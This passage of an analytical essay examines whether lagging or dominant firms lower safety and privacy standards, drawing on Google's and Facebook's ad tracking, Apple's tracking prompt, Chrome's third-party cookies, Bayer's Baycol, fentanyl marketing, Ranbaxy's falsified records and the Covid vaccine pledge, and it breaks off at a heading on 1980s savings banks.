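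However, few people used the controls. A Google spokesperson told Battelle that tens of thousands of people visited the settings page each week, and that for each one who opted out, four edited their interests and ten did nothing. At that rate, fewer than 7,000 of Google's more than 900 million users opted out each week.

The law also did little to discourage tracking. In 2009 the FTC said the industry could regulate itself if companies met certain conditions, including telling people what they were doing. The government's minimum standard was therefore low, and the main deterrent to matching competitors' tracking was the risk of a public backlash. Battelle Media reported in 2010 that the backlash Google had feared never came.

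Another rival, Yahoo, tried to raise a standard. In December 2008, it promised to make its log data anonymous within 90 days, according to eWeek's *Google Launches Interest-Based Advertising*. In 2010, Google still waited 18 months to make the network addresses attached to searches anonymous. Google had adopted Yahoo's more invasive ad targeting but not its shorter deadline for making data anonymous.

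### Facebook and the link to named accounts

By August 2010, Google ran the largest display network in a fragmented market, according to an internal review that Sugiura forwarded to a colleague in *Ad mediators and yield management* (2011). The review listed behavioural targeting with other companies' data as one of the things Google's exchange still needed. It called Facebook and Twitter "wild cards" that were drawing advertisers' budgets away.

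Google also worried about smaller specialists. In its *Display Strategy Working Document* (2012), staff asked why an advertiser would use Google's network when Criteo, a French company, could show ads to the advertiser's past visitors on more websites. Google had created this weakness itself by limiting its network to its own ad exchange to make the exchange more attractive to websites. In this case, staff wanted to match Criteo's reach, not a lower standard of privacy.

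In 2015 Google launched Customer Match, which lets a company upload a list of its customers' email addresses and show ads to those people when they are signed in to Google. Facebook and Twitter already offered something similar. Digiday's *How Google is fighting Facebook with data tied behind its back* quoted an unnamed advertising executive as saying that "Facebook is pushing Google to do all the things it wouldn't do before". Advertising executives are not neutral, because they benefit when Google gives them more data, and none of those quoted was speaking for Google.

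Digiday's sources also suggested that Facebook's conduct gave Google "cover" with users and regulators. In the example of the camera companies, the leader would lose 150 by holding out and 175 by matching its rival. If the rival got people used to the practice, the loss from matching might fall to 125, and the leader would then match even if the rival took no more customers than before. Google's earlier preference for letting others test the boundaries fits this explanation well.

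Google made a more important change in June 2016. Until then, it had by default kept DoubleClick's records of people's browsing separate from their names and Google accounts. It now asked existing users for permission to combine the two, and combined them by default for new accounts. Google could then use what it knew about signed-in users to choose ads for them on other companies' websites, and track them across phones and computers.

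Facebook had announced two years earlier that it would track its users by name on any site with a Facebook button, even if they didn't click it, and data brokers were also linking names to browsing. ProPublica reports that Google's stated reason was that people now used many devices. That is consistent with the fact that a cookie in one browser can't follow someone to another device, while the timing suggests that Google was matching these other companies, but neither fact establishes its motive.

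Internal documents from an Australian court case reveal more about Google's reasons. Yates (2022), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)*, found that Google saw significant commercial value in combining the data and expected its advertising revenue to rise significantly if users consented. The obstacle was an old commitment by DoubleClick not to link browsing records to people's identities without their explicit consent. These documents support the opportunity explanation. However, the case was about whether Google had misled its users, so the regulator had little reason to look for memos about Facebook.

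Yates dismissed the case. He accepted that Google had designed its request to win users' agreement, but found that it had also wanted their consent to be informed. Google had tested earlier versions, found that most users didn't understand that it would combine their data, and revised the wording.

### Rivals, opportunity and dominance

In all three changes, other companies went first.

| Practice | Who had it first | When Google adopted it |
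|---|---|---|
| Choosing ads by the sites a person has visited | AOL's Tacoda and Yahoo, among others | March 2009 |
| Reaching people on an advertiser's customer list | Facebook and Twitter | 2015 |
| Linking browsing on other sites to named accounts | Facebook, in 2014 | June 2016 |

This order is necessary for matching, but it would also have occurred if Google had simply been slow to take a profitable opportunity. Rosenblatt gave his listeners a rough idea of how much money was involved. DoubleClick and Google's own ad server together delivered 18 billion ads a day. If Google could sell a tenth of that space at $1 per thousand views, it would take in $657 million a year. Google had good reason to want that money but could have done without it, since it was less than 3 per cent of the company's 2009 revenue.

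It is hard to tell how far Google was responding to rivals and how far to the chance to make more money. Rosenblatt added that Google could sell that space only if it earned more from each ad than everyone else, and he expected ad networks to compete on the quality of their data. If no rival had tracked people, Google could still have made money by tracking them, but it would have lost fewer auctions by not doing so, and Page and Brin might have held out longer. The documents from 2008 support the view that rivals affected when Google changed its policy, but they don't show that Google would never have changed it otherwise.

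Dominance explains what Google did in 2016 better than what it did in 2009, when it was behind in display advertising. According to AdExchanger's *Project Cheat Sheet*, the US Justice Department argued that the 2016 change had been invaluable to Google's efforts to build and maintain a monopoly. That argument is about the change's effect, which may not have been Google's reason for making it. A US court found in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised advertising markets, but in September 2026 the judge declined to break up the business, as Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) reported.

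Google also had more power over websites than over advertisers. Websites depended heavily on it because changing ad servers, Rosenblatt said, "Takes an act of God". But Google could still fear losing advertisers, who could move their budgets to Facebook. Facebook was growing quickly and had nearly 10 per cent of the world's digital advertising in 2015, compared with Google's 30 per cent. The people Google tracked were in neither group, and they couldn't easily avoid it by choosing another search engine, because its cookies were on so many other sites.

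Whatever the cause, Google's decision affected far more people than a small network's would have. In 2010 its tracking code was on 45 of the 50 most popular US websites, and by 2016 DoubleClick's was on half of the top million. Smaller companies had lowered the industry's minimum safety standard before Google began tracking, but until Google joined them, a large part of the web's advertising still met a higher standard. A rule that bound only the smaller companies would have left Google free to start tracking.

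## Privacy: social networks, phones and browsers

Facebook started out by promising not to track people. It was then a small rival to MySpace, which had 5 million users at the end of 2004 to Facebook's 1 million, and 100 million to Facebook's 12 million two years later. By 2010, though, Facebook was drawing advertisers' budgets away from Google.

### Facebook's promise not to track

Anyone could join MySpace, and by default anyone could see a member's profile. News reports blamed its openness for sexual assaults and suicides. Facebook at first admitted only people with a university email address, and by default showed a profile only to the member's friends and classmates. In its short 2004 privacy policy, the company wrote, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information".

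Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, argues that privacy promises helped Facebook win users from MySpace, and that Facebook abandoned them once its rivals were gone. If she is right, Facebook raised the standard while it was the lagging firm and lowered it after becoming dominant.

A company can read only its own cookies, and only when a browser contacts its server. To follow people around the web, it needs other websites to include code that makes each visitor's browser contact that server. In November 2007 Facebook supplied such code, called Beacon, to companies including the video rental chain Blockbuster. When someone rented a film, Facebook received the title and published it on their page unless they clicked "No, Thanks" in a box about sharing the rental with Facebook.

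A Facebook executive told *The New York Times* that the company received no data about people who declined. Within hours, the security researcher Stefan Berteau showed that it received data about them and about people who had logged out or had no account. Facebook confirmed his findings a few days later.

Beacon failed, and Srinivasan writes that users also defeated a second attempt in 2010. By 2014 Facebook had more than a billion users and Google was closing its social network Orkut. Facebook then began tracking people on other websites for advertising, and this time it succeeded. Srinivasan treats the contrast as direct evidence of monopoly power, because Facebook could now impose a loss of quality that its users had earlier refused.

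Some critics doubt that privacy mattered so much to Facebook's growth. Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) gives the view of an early user who did not read Facebook's statements as promises and saw no breach of antitrust law in its rise. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy* calls Srinivasan's history selective, though not inaccurate. Srinivasan accepts that Facebook's design, its real-name policy and its launch in colleges also attracted people. She cites a study of more than 4,000 students on Facebook, which found that only 1.2 per cent had changed their privacy settings. She takes this to show how much default settings matter, but it could equally mean that most students gave privacy little thought.

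Beacon is also weaker evidence than it looks. Srinivasan says Facebook had overtaken MySpace in the US by mid-2007, but the article she cites is about worldwide visitors in May 2008. So Facebook may still have been behind MySpace when it first broke its promise. Competition did not stop it from trying, and users could object to the hidden tracking only because Berteau had found it.

The change in 2014 also has more than one possible cause. Facebook had sold shares to the public in 2012, so it had new investors to satisfy. It dominated social networking but was a lagging firm in digital advertising, far behind Google, its largest competitor, which already targeted ads by people's browsing. Facebook's dominance is a good explanation of why its users stayed, but competition for advertisers may explain why it wanted to track them. Comparing Facebook before and after the change can't separate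 the effects of dominance from those of competition.

### Apple's permission prompt

Apple raised the standard in April 2021 with a feature for iPhones and iPads called App Tracking Transparency. It works as follows.

1. Apple assigns each device an advertising identifier, a code that lets different companies recognise the same device.
2. An app that wants to combine its data with other companies' data for advertising must first ask the user in a pop-up box, most of whose design and wording Apple decides.
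3. If the user agrees, Apple gives the app the identifier. If the user refuses, the app can still show ads, but it can't use the identifier to recognise that person elsewhere.

PPC Land (2026), a news site about online marketing, reports that 11 to 15 per cent of people agreed after the launch and 38 per cent in early 2026. The two figures come from different sources, so the actual rise may be smaller.

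Suppose an app has 1,000 users and earns $2 a year from each one it can track and $1 from each one it can't. It would earn $2,000 if it could track everyone, but $1,150 if only 15 per cent agreed to tracking. Apple loses nothing from that drop, because it generally takes no share of an app's advertising revenue. But it often takes a commission when users pay for an app. If this app began charging and brought in $1,500, a 15 per cent commission would give Apple an extra $225.

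Apple earned its money from devices and commissions, so it could afford the prompt better than any company that depended on advertising. It told the German competition authority that strict privacy rules helped it to compete. In this case, Apple's structural advantage supported more privacy protection rather than less.

The app's switch to charging was rare. In a four-year study reported by PPC Land, Reinhold Kesler compared apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's, which had no such prompt. The prompt raised the chance that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in every 10,000.

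*Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, expected Apple's tracking prompt to cost it $10 billion in revenue in 2022. This was a forecast rather than a measured loss, and Meta had some reason to estimate high because it opposed the prompt.

Smaller companies probably suffered more in proportion to their size. In *Targeted advertising*, the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, found that small app publishers depended heavily on data from other companies, while Meta and Google had plenty of their own. One advertising firm told the authority that Meta and Google could still follow what users did after seeing an ad. This is fairly good evidence for the constraint link, since the firms without a structural advantage most needed to track people across apps. But Apple did not match them. It controlled the iPhone's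 app store, and the German authority found that publishers made up to 60 per cent of their turnover through Apple's distribution system, so they could hardly leave.

### Apple's own ads and the competition authorities

Apple also sells advertising, especially in its app store, and it did not show the same prompt for its own ads. Apple said in its defence that it used only data from its own services and did not combine them with other companies' data. Sokol and Zhu (2022), in *Harming Competition and Consumers Under the Guise of Protecting Privacy*, accuse it of using privacy to disguise anti-competitive conduct. In a review of the research, *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy-Centric Policies*, Kesler (2022) also points out that a platform's choices about such a policy help determine who wins, and that the platform itself may be among the winners.

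The competition authorities mostly accepted that Apple could protect users beyond what the law requires. They objected to how it had done so.

| Country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | March 2025 | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy | December 2025 | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany | August 2026 | Binding commitments, with no fine and no finding of infringement |
| Poland | October 2026 | Binding commitments |

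The French authority found that users could refuse tracking with one response but had to agree to it twice. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French data protection law, so publishers also had to show their own consent box. Apple asked its own users only once, and did not ask them at all until a later version of its software. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) similarly concluded that Apple could have given users the same protection in a single step. Apple appealed the French fine, and the Paris Court of Appeal had not ruled on the merits as of April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

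In the German authority's preliminary view, the prompt for other companies' apps steered people towards refusing, while the one for Apple's own ads steered them towards agreeing. The first had a raised-hand symbol and used the word "tracking", while the second referred to "personalised advertising". Apple rejected this assessment but agreed to remove the hand and the word "tracking", and to make the two prompts more alike. Publishers will also get up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data.

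*UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) reported that Apple agreed to similar changes in Poland, including dropping the word "tracking". The German commitments bind Apple only in Germany, but *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (Inverardi, Ersen and Seythal, 2026) reported that the changes would apply in almost all EU countries.

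Whether this lowers the safety floor is disputed. Reuter (2026) argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that the German decision weakens a protection that had served users well. Andreas Mundt, president of the German authority, replied to such concerns that its aim was a free and informed choice, not a high rate of consent. The French data protection authority had earlier advised that small changes could remove the double request without weakening the prompt. It listed the mention of tracking among the features worth keeping, but Germany and Poland have now had Apple remove that mention.

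Apple could have treated everyone equally by putting the same warning on its own ads, without making the prompt milder for everyone. The complaints came from associations of publishers and advertisers, one of which had Meta as a member, and some of them wanted to stop Apple from imposing any extra privacy rules on other companies. If more people now agree to tracking, firms that depend on data will have lowered a leader's standard by complaining to a regulator, without winning any customers from Apple. The German deadline falls around mid-December 2026, so it is too early to measure the effect.

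### Browsers and third-party cookies

Browser makers can impose a minimum standard in much the same way. A third-party cookie is set by a company other than the website a person is visiting, such as an advertising network whose code is on the site. If the browser refuses these cookies, the network loses its easiest way to recognise that person on other sites. By 2020, Apple's Safari, Mozilla's Firefox and Brave, a small browser marketed on privacy, restricted third-party cookies by default.

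None of the three companies depended on tracking people for its income. Apple sold devices, and most of Mozilla's income came from search engines that paid to be the default in Firefox. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and runs a large business placing ads on other companies' websites. Tracking helps that business much more than it helps search advertising.

Google did plan to follow its smaller rivals. In 2019 it launched the Privacy Sandbox, a project to replace third-party cookies with tools that would reveal less about each person. With one of these tools, Topics, Chrome would record a user's interests and share some of them with advertisers. Digital rights campaigners had complained that an earlier version would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting. Google dropped that version but kept its plan to remove the cookies, then repeatedly postponed the removal.

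| Date | Google's position on third-party cookies in Chrome |
|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Start removing them in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Start in early 2025, if the UK competition authority agrees |
| July 2024 | Keep them and let users choose |
| April 2025 | Keep the existing settings |
| October 2025 | Retire most of the tools meant to replace them |

In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025), Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge of the project, gave low adoption as a reason for retiring the tools, including several for Android phones. Websites and advertisers had little reason to adopt them while third-party cookies still worked, so Google's own delays partly caused the low adoption. Google had switched off third-party cookies for 1 per cent of Chrome users as a test. In *PSA*, the Chrome team announced that it would switch them back on for these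 users, probably by the end of 2025. Chrome therefore still accepts third-party cookies unless the user turns them off.

The smaller firms raised the standard by blocking more tracking, but Google did not match them. Chrome still kept its lead, so Google seems to have lost too few users to come under pressure.

Fortune (2024) reports that the UK competition authority considered Google's plans to remove third-party cookies anti-competitive, and that this forced the delay in 2022. Protecting its advertising income may therefore not be the only reason Google kept the cookies. Other advertising companies relied on them, while Google knew a great deal about people from their Google accounts. Removing the cookies might have hurt Google's rivals more than Google, just as Apple's prompt seems to have hurt small publishers more than Meta.

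Google's explanation in April 2025, as the law firm Hunton summarised it, was that publishers, regulators and advertisers still disagreed about the change. PPC Land notes that the announcement came five days after the US monopoly ruling against Google's advertising business. That ruling gave Google good reason to avoid a step that would weaken its competitors further. By then its income and its legal troubles both favoured keeping the cookies, and the outcome does not show which mattered more.

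### Market share and data collection in mobile apps

The histories of Facebook, Apple and Google may be unusual. Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (*Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, 2019) studied more than 1.5 million apps in Google's Play Store over two years.

The store recommends similar apps on each app's page. Kesler and his co-authors used these recommendations to identify competing apps and divide the store into several thousand small markets. They estimated market shares from the number of installations and ratings. According to ZEW's *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*, they measured data collection by counting how many of 25 sensitive permissions an app requested, such as access to the user's location or contacts.

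Kesler and colleagues found that apps collected more data in markets that a few apps dominated, and that apps with larger market shares collected more than their competitors. They found this pattern whether they compared different apps at one time, followed apps over time, or used changes in competition that came from outside the market. According to ZEW, apps with high market shares were also more likely to share data with other companies.

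This counts against the idea that lagging firms are usually the worst offenders, and it fits Srinivasan's account of Facebook. However, a permission shows what an app can collect, not what it does collect. A popular app may also ask for more permissions because it has more features, such as a map that needs the user's location. The study also measures how market position relates to data collection and doesn't test whether one app copies another, so a struggling app could still have started a practice that the leading apps later took up. Earlier work by Kummer and Schulte found, in contrast, that larger firms collected less sensitive data than smaller ones.

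### Revenue and rank

In these histories, how a company made money is a better guide to whether it restricted tracking than its market rank. Companies that earned money from tracking allowed it, while those that didn't could block it without losing that income. Apple, which had great power over app publishers, restricted tracking, but Google, which led the browser market, allowed it. Among the smaller firms, Brave and Mozilla restricted tracking, while many small app publishers depended on it.

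Apple provides the most useful comparison because it showed the same users two different prompts. The prompt for advertising that earned Apple nothing was discouraging, while the one for advertising it sold itself was more inviting. Apple's rank can't explain the difference, because the company was the same in both cases. But Apple may have sincerely believed that combining data across companies was worse for privacy than using its own data.

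Facebook's privacy practices are harder to explain by its source of income. Facebook and MySpace both relied on advertising, yet Facebook had much stricter default settings, and it later began tracking people without changing how it made money. Google also sold ads for years before it targeted them based on people's browsing. A company's source of income may help predict what it will be tempted to do, but not when it will do it.

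It is therefore plausible that a company's source of revenue predicts its privacy practices better than its rank does, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a handful of well-known companies, and competition authorities influenced the outcome in both the phone and browser cases. The cause may also run the other way, if founders who care about privacy choose a business that doesn't need people's data, as Brave's may have done. A better test would be a company whose source of revenue changed while its rank stayed the same. Apple could become such a company, because it has been expanding its advertising business, most recently into Maps.

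## Pharmaceuticals: late entrants under a licensing regulator

Unlike tracking people, selling a new medicine requires a license from a regulator. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether a drug's demonstrated benefits outweigh its known risks. Market leaders and newcomers face the same test, so licensing sets a public minimum standard before the first sale. Proposals to license or test AI models before release use the same idea.

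Companies still decide which doses to apply for, how to promote a drug, how fast to investigate reports of harm and how honestly to keep factory records. Licensing also tends to miss rare harms. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004), in *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, write that each statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, had only several thousand patient-years of use when it was approved. If a drug causes severe muscle damage in 5 of every 10,000 people who take it for a year, trials covering 4,000 patient-years would produce two cases on average, with about a one in seven chance of producing none.

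In the late 1990s, US rules required companies to pass on reports of suspected side effects, but did not make clear who had to respond with a new study or a stronger warning. Companies had not started more than half of the post-approval studies they had promised. From 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to fund faster reviews of new drugs, but barred it from spending that money on monitoring drugs already on sale.

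### Bayer's weak statin

Bayer launched cerivastatin, sold as Baycol, in February 1998 as the sixth statin on the US market. The sales leaders were Pfizer's Lipitor and Merck's Zocor. In 2000 each sold nearly ten times as much as Baycol, which had 3.5 per cent of the world market, according to The Pharma Letter's *Baycol withdrawal blow for Bayer but little impact on global statins*.

The FDA initially approved Baycol only at 0.2 and 0.3 mg a day. The higher dose lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by about 28 per cent. Lipitor's lowest dose did roughly as well, and its highest lowered LDL by 60 per cent. Large trials had also shown that several older statins prevented heart disease, while Bayer had no such evidence for Baycol.

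Bayer priced Baycol aggressively and applied for stronger doses. The FDA approved 0.4 mg in May 1999 and 0.8 mg in July 2000. According to *The Rise and Fall of Baycol/Lipobay*, a business school case study, sales rose at the higher doses and were on course for $1 billion.

Baycol therefore lacked a structural advantage, but Bayer was in a stronger position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bayer Shares May Suffer on Baycol Lawsuits*, Bayer was Germany's biggest drug maker and Baycol was its third best-selling drug. At its original doses, Baycol probably had poor prospects against five alternatives. Bayer could have accepted that and made less profit, so it was under less pressure than a company that must repay a loan to survive.

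### What Bayer knew about muscle damage

Statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, muscle breakdown that can lead to kidney failure and death. Psaty and his co-authors used internal documents from a Texas lawsuit to trace what Bayer knew about this risk.

Within about 100 days of Baycol's launch, Bayer had seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or signs of severe muscle damage. Six of the patients were apparently American, and five of those six also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. If 1.5 per cent of Baycol users also took gemfibrozil, the probability of finding five such patients among six by chance was about one in 220 million.

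Bayer could have tested for an interaction between Baycol and gemfibrozil within weeks. Other researchers did so in a three-day experiment with ten people, published in 2002. They found that gemfibrozil made a 0.3 mg dose of Baycol act like about 1.7 mg, more than twice the highest dose the FDA ever approved. Bayer mentioned the interaction on Baycol's label in 1998 and strengthened the wording in May 1999, but it did not tell doctors to rule out the combination until December 1999. The results of Bayer's own experiment reached its safety committee around April 2001.

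The December warning had little effect. Patients taking both drugs made up 63 per cent of confirmed cases between March and August 1999, and 62 per cent between March and July 2000.

Bayer also had evidence that high doses of Baycol were dangerous even for patients not taking gemfibrozil. In July 1999 a trial of a 1.6 mg dose found that about 12 per cent of patients had severe rises in an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Company scientists described "an exponential increase of side effects" between 0.8 and 1.6 mg. In August a company committee decided not to publish the results, and seven weeks later Bayer applied to sell the 0.8 mg dose.

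That December, an internal analysis estimated that rhabdomyolysis was about ten times as common in people taking Baycol without gemfibrozil as in people taking other statins. In March 2000, company scientists reported that Baycol "substantially elevates risk". Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer gave these analyses to the FDA, which approved the 0.8 mg dose four months later. In Harder's *Dangerous Practices*, a lawyer for Bayer says the company gave the FDA all the required information. Both accounts may be correct, because the rules required Bayer to pass on individual reports of harm.

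Psaty and his co-authors had worked as paid expert witnesses in the litigation, and trial exhibits give an incomplete picture of a company. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist whose article Bayer submitted to the same journal, replied that doctors' reports are too patchy for reliable comparisons between drugs. He thought Baycol's prompt withdrawal after rigorous studies showed how the system should work, but agreed that asking companies to monitor their own drugs creates a conflict of interest.

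Even so, the order of events is good evidence of risk-taking, because Bayer applied for a stronger dose after its own trial had shown how quickly the danger grew with the dose. The evidence that it did so because it was behind its competitors is less direct. It comes from Baycol's weak first doses and the sales that followed the stronger ones, not from a memo in which executives gave that reason.

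### Deaths and withdrawal

Bayer withdrew Baycol on 8 August 2001. Its letter to doctors, *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001), attributed the withdrawal to continued prescribing of Baycol with gemfibrozil, but also acknowledged a higher rate of reports at 0.8 mg alone.

In 2002 three FDA scientists, Staffa, Chang and Green, published a comparison of deaths from rhabdomyolysis across statins. For each statin, they divided the US deaths reported to the FDA before 26 June 2001 by the number of prescriptions.

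| Statin | Prescriptions (millions) | Reported deaths | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin (Lipitor) | 140.4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lovastatin | 99.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Pravastatin | 81.4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Simvastatin (Zocor) | 116.1 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Cerivastatin (Baycol) | 9.8 | 31 | 3.16 |

Baycol's rate was 16 times that of lovastatin and 86 times that of pravastatin. Gemfibrozil explains only part of the difference, because Baycol's rate was still 10 to 50 times higher among patients who had not taken gemfibrozil. Doctors don't report every death, and they may report more of them for a drug with a bad reputation. Psaty and colleagues argue that such biases can make a ratio of two or three hard to interpret, but can't plausibly explain ratios this large.

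A later study used health plan records for more than 250,000 people who took statins, so it did not depend on doctors choosing to report cases. Harder reports that the study found rhabdomyolysis was 12 times as common with Baycol as with other statins. Among patients who took Baycol with gemfibrozil, there was more than one case a year for every ten people.

### Whether rivals followed Bayer

Merck also introduced a stronger dose. Prescriber Insights' *new 80 mg Zocor (simvastatin) tablet* reported in August 1998 that Merck would promote the tablet as an alternative to Lipitor. The FDA had not yet approved either of Bayer's stronger doses, so Merck was not copying them.

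The 80 mg dose turned out to have a similar problem. In a seven-year trial that FDA (2011) summarised, 52 patients on 80 mg developed muscle damage, compared with one on 20 mg, although none died of rhabdomyolysis. The FDA then advised doctors not to start new patients on the dose, which lowered LDL by only 6 per cent more than 40 mg. About 2.1 million Americans received prescriptions for it in 2010.

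Merck and Bayer were both trying to compete with Lipitor, which lowered cholesterol more than other statins. Weaker drugs could approach its results only at doses closer to those that damaged muscle. The pressure to take more risk therefore came from a leader that had not cut corners, rather than from a weak firm.

AstraZeneca, the next company to enter the market, applied in June 2001 to sell its statin, Crestor, at doses of up to 80 mg. In trials, several patients on 80 mg had severe muscle damage or rhabdomyolysis. The FDA refused that dose and asked for more trials of 40 mg. David Orloff, the official in charge, told the FDA's *Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2003) that the experience with Baycol had made muscle damage a particularly important concern. He said the resulting body of evidence was by far the largest for any statin before approval.

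The consumer group Public Citizen still opposed Crestor. Its *Testimony on Rosuvastatin (Crestor)* pointed out that the trials had produced seven cases of rhabdomyolysis, which had not happened before approval with any earlier statin, including Baycol. But in 2005 the FDA concluded that Crestor's risk of serious muscle damage was similar to that of other statins on the market. The extra trials delayed the launch, according to TCTMD's *Requiem for a Heavyweight* (2016), yet Crestor went on to sell $5 billion to $6 billion a year. A late entrant could therefore meet a higher standard than its predecessors and still sell well.

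There is no good evidence that any rival matched Bayer's conduct with Baycol, so the third link fails. Lipitor's maker had nothing to gain from a riskier dose, and any company would have needed FDA approval to sell one. The safety standard for new statins rose after Baycol's withdrawal because the FDA demanded more from the next applicant.

Withholding bad results was more widespread, and leading firms did it too. Pfizer led the statin market and did not need Bayer's example to withhold data. Harder reports that a study completed in 2000 had suggested a link between Pfizer's arthritis drug Celebrex and heart problems. Pfizer did not release the data until after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, a similar drug, in 2004.

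### Fentanyl and the limits of a licence

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others. US law restricts companies' promotion of these off-label uses, and the authorities usually learn of a breach only after patients have taken the drug. Promotion is therefore a better test of what happens when the regulator has less control.

Actiq, a lozenge containing the powerful opioid fentanyl, was the first product in its market. In 1998 the FDA approved it for the small group of cancer patients who already took opioids and suffered sudden bouts of severe pain. According to the US Justice Department, the company Cephalon promoted Actiq from 2001 for migraines, injuries and other kinds of pain. In 2008 Cephalon pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and agreed to pay $425 million, roughly equal to Actiq's 2005 sales, over its promotion of Actiq and two other drugs.

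Insys, a small company, began selling Subsys, a fentanyl spray with a similarly narrow licence, in 2012 and depended heavily on it. The company paid prescribing doctors to give lectures, many of them shams, and its staff falsely told insurers that patients had cancer. In 2019 a federal jury convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four former colleagues of racketeering conspiracy. Insys filed for bankruptcy the following month.

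Cephalon, the established seller, began selling off-label about a decade before Insys entered the market. This counts against the claim, because Insys, the late entrant, took up a practice the leader had already made profitable. Insys then went further by bribing doctors, which fits the first two links better.

Galena Biopharma, another small company that was late to sell a fentanyl product, paid more than $7.5 million in 2017 to settle allegations that it too had paid doctors to prescribe its drug. Galena might have copied Insys, but each company could also have turned to payments independently, since both had to win over the same few specialists with little money and no established product.

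### Ranbaxy's factory records

Generic drug makers sell copies of existing medicines, so they compete mainly on price and on how soon they enter the market. Under US law, the first company that applies to copy a drug can get 180 days without competition from other applicants. Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker, won this right for Lipitor.

In 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Companies have to test stored medicines every few months to check whether they deteriorate. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, and gave the FDA false dates.

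Ranbaxy was a leader in India but a challenger in the United States. The reward for applying first gives any generic maker a reason to hurry, so even a company that isn't behind can cut corners, as with the scientists racing to publish protein structures.

FDA inspectors later found unreliable records at other factories in India and China. Honest firms may have lowered their standards to compete with Ranbaxy's costs, or many firms may have faced the same pressure all along and inspectors had started to look harder. Rivals couldn't copy a fraud they didn't know about, but they could still lose business to a company that saved money through it.

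The licence depended on the records, so falsifying them undermined it. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, alerted the FDA in 2005, and the agency blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in 2008.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, after trials in only 76 people. The vaccine had not yet completed a late-stage trial, in which researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fall ill. On 8 September nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, pledged to seek approval only after such a trial had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective.

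Sputnik's developer, a Russian state institute, got its vaccine approved earlier than the companies that signed, but had a far smaller international business than most of them. None of those companies followed its example. If they had, a weaker competitor would have lowered the standard for everyone. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation in the United States on 20 November, with results from a trial of more than 40,000 people.

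The FDA had given them a strong reason to wait. In June it said that a vaccine should be at least 50 per cent effective, and in October it asked for a median of two months' safety data after the final dose. A company that broke the pledge would have gained nothing in the US market, because its application would have failed. Sputnik could not take customers there without FDA approval either. In the camera company example, this corresponds to a rival that threatens to take almost none of the leader's 100 customers.

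The companies also needed public trust because they had to persuade healthy people to accept an injection. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 per cent in May to 51 per cent in September. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the November election, and many people feared that the date would be chosen for political reasons. A rushed vaccine from one company could have damaged confidence in every company's vaccine, so each had a reason to care about its competitors' standards.

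Liability probably mattered less, because in March 2020 the US government had protected makers of Covid-19 vaccines from lawsuits over injuries, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

The effect of the pledge is hard to measure. It carried no penalty, and the companies closest to approval had already started the trials it required. India's regulator asked for less evidence, and in January 2021 it authorised Covaxin before a late-stage trial had shown whether the vaccine worked. Its maker, Bharat Biotech, had not signed the pledge. This suggests that regulators' criteria did more than the pledge to maintain the standard.

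### Who examines the evidence

Pre-sale approval stopped Crestor's 80 mg dose and left vaccine makers little to gain from rushing. It failed to stop Baycol's 0.8 mg dose, when the company apparently knew more than the regulator. Warnings on the label did not stop doctors from combining Baycol with gemfibrozil, and Cephalon faced penalties only years after it began promoting Actiq off-label.

Liability also took effect slowly. Bayer eventually faced more than 7,800 lawsuits, and by the time of the Texas trial in 2003 it had paid $125 million to settle about 450 of them, according to News On 6's *$100 million lawsuit questions Bayer's handling of recalled cholesterol drug*. The risk of such costs had not stopped it from applying for the 0.8 mg dose. A company that expects to keep damaging results private may also expect to avoid liability for them.

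Psaty and his co-authors describe a case from the same years that ended differently. Between September 1998 and July 1999, doctors reported 15 cases of bowel obstruction in children given a new rotavirus vaccine. Those reports led to a check against populations with more complete records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer stopped selling it after consulting the FDA. The early reports were no more complete than those on Baycol, but a public body with no sales at stake took part in deciding how to respond.

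## Finance: savings banks in the 1980s and mortgage lenders before 2008

Bank regulators, like drug regulators, decide who may enter a business and can inspect a firm's records afterwards. In the 1980s, US regulators knowingly let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations keep operating. These institutions, also called thrifts, took in savings and lent them out as home mortgages. The relevant measure is capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, and the lagging firms are the thrifts that had none left.

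### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

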